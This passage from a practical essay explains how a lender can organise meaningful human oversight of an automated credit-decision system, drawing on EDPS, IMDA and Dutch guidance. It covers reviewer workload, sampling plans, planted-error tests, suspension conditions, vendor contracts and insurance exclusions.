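The head of consumer lending is a sensible risk owner, because she can move the cut-off, hire reviewers and switch the system off. PwC Singapore has a similar role, a "use case owner", for an application that drafts internal reports. IMDA describes this person as accountable for responsible use and for ensuring appropriate human oversight. It does not mention a power to switch the application off, a power that matters more for loans than for draft reports.

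An advisory group cannot provide enough oversight if it has no power to change how a system is used. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group that could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

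The head of lending has a conflict of interest, since she gains from fast approvals and cheap review. Someone outside her department, such as an internal auditor, should test the reviewers and report to the board. She and the chief executive sign a one-page record that lists what she may do without asking anyone and names a deputy for when she is away.

### Repair the system before relying on review

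In a pilot, the lender's system gets 80 of 1,000 applications wrong. In 30 of those 80, it misread a self-employed applicant's accounts. The vendor fixes this fault, which leaves 50 errors a day. If the vendor had refused, the lender could have had loan officers, rather than the system, decide self-employed applicants' cases.

This step matters even when a person will check the results. According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, assumed that doctors would catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

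The lender should also compare error rates between groups. Comparing them by ethnicity or health requires sensitive data, which the GDPR generally prohibits processing. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Omnibus gives deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

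The record for this step is a test report showing the number of errors for each group before and after each repair. It should also list the faults the lender has decided to accept.

### Define the overseer's job

Reviewers need a more specific instruction than "review the file". The lender's reviewers compare the system's figures for income and debt with the documents, and check that the reason for a refusal follows from the lending rules. They should also be able to use facts the system never had, such as an employer's letter confirming a new permanent contract. In its guidance, the Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

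A lender can show reviewers the documents first and the system's result last. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before showing them the system's, where time allows. This makes it harder for reviewers to copy the system. It also leaves two recorded decisions, so the lender can see how often the system's result changed a reviewer's mind.

Each reviewer gets six minutes per file and at most 60 files a day, or six hours of productive work. The six-minute figure should be based on timing experienced loan officers on ordinary files. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight. Volume targets can undermine both measures. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review because management rewarded the number they issued.

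Staff can also have formal authority that they are unable to use in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The lender's reviewers should be able to approve a refused application without a manager's consent, perhaps up to a set loan amount, and should know whom to ask when in doubt. PPC Land reports that organisations responding to a Dutch consultation wanted clearer steps for reviewers who are in doubt.

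The record is a job description for the reviewers and a rota that shows the lender has enough of them.

### Full review, a sample or only the refusals

Full review takes 1,000 × 6 minutes, or 100 hours a day. If each reviewer does six productive hours a day, the work takes 16.7 reviewers, so the lender needs 17. If each works 220 of the 250 days the lender is open, it needs 19.

Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are wrong refusals and 20 are wrong approvals. Reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 4% of the correct results.

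| Plan | Hours a day | People | Wrong results left | Wrongly refused applicants left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Full review | 100 | 17 | About 50 | About 39 |
| Random 10% sample | 10 | 2 | About 50 | About 31 |
| All 200 refusals | 20 | 4 | About 34 | About 8 |

Full review does not reduce the total number of errors, because reviewers correct 37 or 38 and add 38. It also increases the number of people the lender wrongly refuses, because reviewers approve 22 or 23 of the 30 people the system had wrongly refused but turn down about 31 of the 780 it had rightly approved. Real reviewers may be more reluctant to turn down an approved applicant than to approve a refused one, in which case full review would do better. But each of the 17 reviewers would still see only about 59 files a day, too few to notice patterns such as the system refusing single parents unusually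 often.

Checking a random sample takes little work and lets the lender estimate the error rate and find such patterns. But it misses about 45 of the 50 errors each day, and the EDPS points out that people outside the sample may have no immediate way to seek redress. At least 180 refusals a day would also involve no human, so the lender would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

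Reviewing only the high-impact cases, which here are the refusals, does best on these numbers. But it misses the 20 wrong approvals, and some of those borrowers will take on debts they can't afford.

The lender could instead send reviewers the cases about which the system is least certain, but that would miss confident mistakes, such as a very low score caused by someone else's debts. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that human approval is only one step a governance system can use, and that the important work is deciding when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer. Their point about agents also holds for loans.

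An organisation can cover most of the gaps by reviewing all 200 of each day's refusals and a random 40 of the approvals. This takes 24 person-hours a day, which is exactly four people's work. Over 20 working days the sample would include 800 approvals, about 20 of them wrong, which is enough for the risk owner to see whether something is going badly.

### Test reviewers with planted errors

The 75% catch rate was an assumption, but the lender can measure the actual rate. Software called Threat Image Projection already does this for security staff who screen bags by X-ray. It inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she found or missed each one.

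The lender's auditor takes old applications with known correct answers, changes the names and inserts errors of a kind that has occurred before, such as another person's debt. She adds three a day to the reviewers' files for 20 working days and removes them before any letter goes out. Reviewing the 60 files takes six hours in total.

If reviewers catch 45 of the 60, the catch rate is 75%. With so few files, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 63% to 84%. It includes 76%, the break-even rate under full review, so the result doesn't show whether review helps or harms. Reviewers would have to catch at least 53 of the 60 for the whole interval to lie above 76%.

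The same result would be favourable if the lender reviewed only refusals. With about 7 wrong overrides against 30 errors, the break-even rate would be 23%, far below the bottom of the interval. A company should therefore check whether it is giving its current reviewers the right files before spending money on better reviewers.

The break-even rate is an estimate because it depends on how often reviewers overturn correct results. If the 4% comes from 24 wrong overrides in 600 correct files, the interval around it is about 2.7% to 5.9%. For full review, the break-even rate could then be anywhere from 51% to above 100%, and no reviewer could reach a rate above 100%. For refusals, the range is narrower, from 15% to 33%. The auditor should therefore test both correct and faulty files, with more correct files than faulty ones.

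Planted errors can also mislead if they are cruder than real ones, because the catch rate will then look too good. The interval is calculated as if each file were an independent trial, so it is too narrow if one exhausted reviewer accounts for most of the misses. Sixty files spread over four people are too few to judge any individual, so the lender shouldn't use the results to discipline anyone. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only where this affects neither the operators' performance nor the public, and looking for root causes rather than scapegoats after failures.

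### Why the override rate misleads

Companies may prefer to count overrides, because the software already does it. IMDA warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and the EDPS lists override frequency as one possible measure. But two teams can have the same rate and very different results:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 75 | 75 |
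| Errors corrected, out of 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Errors added | 30 | 65 |
| Wrong results left | 35 | 105 |

When loan officers nearly always agree with a credit score, the score may be reliable or the officers may not be checking it. The same ambiguity applies to VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Response times are also hard to interpret. A reviewer may answer quickly because they are tired or because the file is easy. And if managers set a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by overturning a few results at random.

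Checking whether the overrides were right is more useful. If all errors count equally, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct. When the lender reviews refusals, it can expect about 29 overrides a day, roughly 22 of them correct. A second loan officer who doesn't know what the system or the first reviewer decided could re-examine all 29 in about three hours. This doesn't reveal the errors that reviewers missed, so the lender needs the planted errors too.

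### Set the conditions for suspension

People find it hard to stop a profitable system in the middle of a busy day, so the risk owner should decide beforehand what will stop it. The lender's list might read:

- the system refuses more than 250 applications in a day;
- the vendor changes the model before the lender has tested the new version;
- more than one day's refusals are waiting for review;
- the logs stop recording.

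If the lender refuses an average of 200 applications a day, chance alone would push the number above 225 on five or six days a year, but almost never above 250. Staff would learn to ignore an alarm set at 225, so 250 is a better limit in this example. In practice, the number of applications varies with paydays and holidays, so the lender should set the limit from its own records.

Any reviewer should be able to pause the system, and only the risk owner should restart it. The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says operators must be able to use it without reprisal.

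Stopping the whole system would create a large backlog. If a loan officer needs half an hour to decide an application without the system, four officers can handle 48 a day, and about 950 will pile up. The owner would be under great pressure to switch the system back on. A partial stop is often enough. The system can keep approving loans while the lender holds all refusals. IMDA recommends that companies block an agent's action by default when the approval process fails. For the lender, the action to block is sending the refusal letter. Refusing everyone in the queue would itself harm applicants.

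The record consists of the signed list of conditions and a log of each time one occurred and what the owner did. If she kept the system running, the log should include her reason.

### Sign off the residual risk

When reviewers check every refusal, the lender still makes about 34 wrong decisions a day. Reviewers miss 7 or 8 wrong refusals and wrongly approve about 7 people, and the system wrongly approves another 20. On these figures, letting reviewers overturn any of the 40 sampled approvals would add nearly one error a day, so the lender uses that sample only to measure the error rate.

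The sign-off should state the residual risk as a number of people. Over a year of 250 working days, the lender would wrongly refuse about 1,900 applicants, though the interval from the planted-error test means the number could be anywhere from 1,200 to 2,800. A director may respond to that estimate by asking what it would cost to halve the number, while "residual risk: medium" gives them very little to decide.

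The person who signs should be senior to the head of lending and free to refuse. The signature should expire after six months, or earlier if the vendor changes the model, because an update can make the reviewers' training obsolete. The record should also include how refused applicants can appeal and how many appeals succeed. In the Dutch benefits scandal, few parents objected, but most objections in the study's sample succeeded. A similar pattern at the lender would be a reason to distrust its estimate of residual risk.

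### Write the evidence into the contract

The lender can carry out most of these steps only if the vendor cooperates. Four clauses matter most:

| Clause | What the lender should ask for |
|---|---|
| Logs | The model version, inputs, score, reasons and cut-off for each application, in a form the lender can export, including after the contract ends |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice with test results, and the right to keep the old version until the lender has tested the new one |
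| Incident reports | Notice within 48 hours of any serious fault, even if another customer found it |
| Indemnity | Payment for claims caused by faults in the model, outside the general cap on liability |

The periods are suggestions. The log clause should also say which company must produce the records for a court, since Workday and its customers could each say the other is responsible. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short if applicants have years to sue. The GDPR does not allow the lender to keep personal data indefinitely, so the lender should base the retention period on the deadline for claims and write down the reason.

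An indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor can pay. The vendor will also want to exclude claims that arise because the lender ignored the vendor's instructions. The lender may then have to prove that its reviewers were competent and had enough time, so its oversight records could also help it collect on the indemnity.

A small customer may not get these terms. In the Dutch consultation, organisations doubted whether they had the authority to impose requirements on outside developers. If the contract leaves gaps, IMDA advises companies to reconsider whether the system is within their risk tolerance. If important security and control features are missing, it advises them to look for an alternative or limit how they use the system. The lender could, for example, let the system approve loans but leave every refusal to its own staff. This is less efficient, but it requires much less from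 the vendor.

### Check what the insurance excludes

Insurance can pay for the remaining harm if the policy covers AI. Many older liability policies don't mention AI and may cover it because they don't exclude it, which is known as "silent" cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes model policy terms, has offered American insurers three standard exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies.

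These exclusions would probably change little for the lender, because general liability policies mostly do not cover a refused applicant's financial loss anyway. The wording also defines generative AI as a system "with the ability to create content or responses" (quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). A conventional credit model that produces only a number may fall outside that definition, although an insurer could argue that a score is a response. If the system also uses a language model to write refusal letters, the exclusion becomes much easier to apply.

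An exclusion from Berkley, another American insurer, is more dangerous for the lender. It applies to professional and directors' liability policies, which would more naturally cover a claim over a bad lending decision. It excludes claims over any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. It also excludes claims over a company's AI policies and procedures and its breach of any legal duty concerning the use of AI, so it could exclude a claim that the lender had overworked its reviewers.

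Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted such terms. In July a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, though some might charge more for the risk instead of excluding it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are replacing silent cover with wording that expressly includes AI. But the label "AI cover" can be misleading. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC has added AI cover to its intellectual property policy, which would not help with a claim over a wrongly refused loan.

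John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but he is right about the confusion, because software now often contains some AI and an insurer with a broad exclusion could dispute a claim that has little to do with AI.

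Specialist policies do not necessarily fill the gap. Testudo, a firm that set out to sell AI cover through the Lloyd's market in London, designed its policy to cover third parties' financial losses from errors by generative AI. A lender with a conventional, non-generative model could therefore fall under Berkley's exclusion without qualifying for Testudo's cover. The lender should send its insurer the inventory entry and ask for written confirmation of whether its policy would cover a lawsuit from an applicant whose income the system misread and whose reviewer missed the error.

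### What official guidance adds

The EDPS and IMDA publications agree on much, including clear responsibilities, training about automation bias and regular checks on human reviewers. The EDPS starts with the false assumptions people make about oversight, such as the belief that having a person in the process makes it safe, whereas IMDA starts with the aim of helping organisations adopt agents with greater confidence. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale, so it combines human approval at important checkpoints with automated monitoring.

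The EDPS checklist is more useful to the lender than Singapore's framework because it deals with decisions about people and covers workloads, planted anomalies and appeals. Singapore's framework would become more relevant if the lender let an agent collect documents or negotiate repayment plans. Neither binds a private European lender. The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions and says it is not a formal compliance tool. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance on human intervention comes closest to the lender's situation. It explains GDPR duties, and the press release announcing it, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), mentions loan applications as an example.

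The checklist recommends measuring how many errors reviewers detect, but sets no minimum rate. It also doesn't define how "frequent" human intervention must be before a system should not go live. The lender's reviewers overturn about 29 of 200 refusals, or 15%, which a strict reader could already consider too many.

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects, but this can be expensive. Suppose a second reviewer also reads all 200 refusals, and either reviewer can overturn one. If their mistakes are independent, the number of remaining wrong refusals falls from 7 or 8 a day to about 2, but wrong approvals by reviewers rise from 7 to 13. The total number of errors hardly changes, and the lender needs about twice as many reviewers. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because both read the same misleading documents. A second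 reviewer makes more sense for large loans and for files that the first reviewer found difficult.

### Cost and small firms

If a reviewer costs €60,000 a year, full review costs about €1 million and the four-person plan costs €240,000, or just under €1 per application received. The reviewers approve about 5,600 creditworthy customers a year whom the system would have rejected, and at a profit of €100 each, those customers would bring in €560,000. However, the reviewers also wrongly approve about 1,700 people a year, and the losses on those loans could easily cancel the gain. The repair to the system removes 30 errors a day without adding reviewers, so it is probably the lender's best use of money.

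A small lender with 40 applications a day can manage the reviewing, because it refuses only about eight of them and reviewing those takes 48 minutes. Separating the roles is harder, because the owner, the reviewer and the tester may be the same person. An outside accountant or another small lender could run the planted-error test. A tester who adds one planted-error file every other day needs 120 working days to reach 60, so the firm would get a usable result only about twice a year. A trade association could speed this up by giving the same test files to all its members and pooling the results, although a pooled figure could hide one member's bad reviewing.

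The AI Act reduces some burdens for smaller companies, and the Omnibus extended several of these measures to small mid-caps. But Article 26 has no exemption for small deployers, so their reviewers need the same competence, training and authority as a large bank's.

### When records become paperwork

A serious objection is that these measures could produce six documents and leave the 48-second reviews unchanged. Toeslagen adopted its impact assessment sixteen months after it last ran the model. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that the Act requires a competent person with authority, but that nobody says who this is or how to do the job, and that companies' systems penalise the person who overrides them. She also cites a report that several contractors whom OpenAI used to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A rota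 would have recorded those contractors as working even though AI was doing the grading.

Good public figures on how many organisations have named a risk owner or ever tested a reviewer are hard to find. Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large companies named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents, but this measures what leaders consider important, not what their companies have done. A survey that asked for the date of the last reviewer test would be more informative.

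An auditor can at least check whether each record still has any connection with the work:

| Record | Sign that it has become paperwork |
|---|---|
| Inventory entry | It lists a model version that the vendor has replaced |
| Risk owner's appointment | The owner has never seen a test result, or must ask permission to stop the system |
| Test report | The same known faults appear every time |
| Job description and rota | Reviewers regularly handle more files than the limit |
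| Suspension conditions | A condition occurred, the system kept running and nobody wrote down why |
| Residual-risk sign-off | It contains no number, or it has expired |

Honest records also carry a legal risk. A written prediction that the lender will wrongly refuse 1,900 people a year would be very useful to an applicant's lawyer, so the lender's own lawyers may advise against recording it. Workday kept its bias tests confidential through attorney-client privilege. A company that never measures its errors has none to disclose, which gives companies a reason not to measure them. But Article 26 will require the lender to monitor its system anyway, and authorities must take mitigation into account when they set a fine. The EDPS describes a proposal for organisations to publish the results of tests of their human oversight. If lenders had to do that, careful lenders would no longer be the only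 ones with records that could be used against them.
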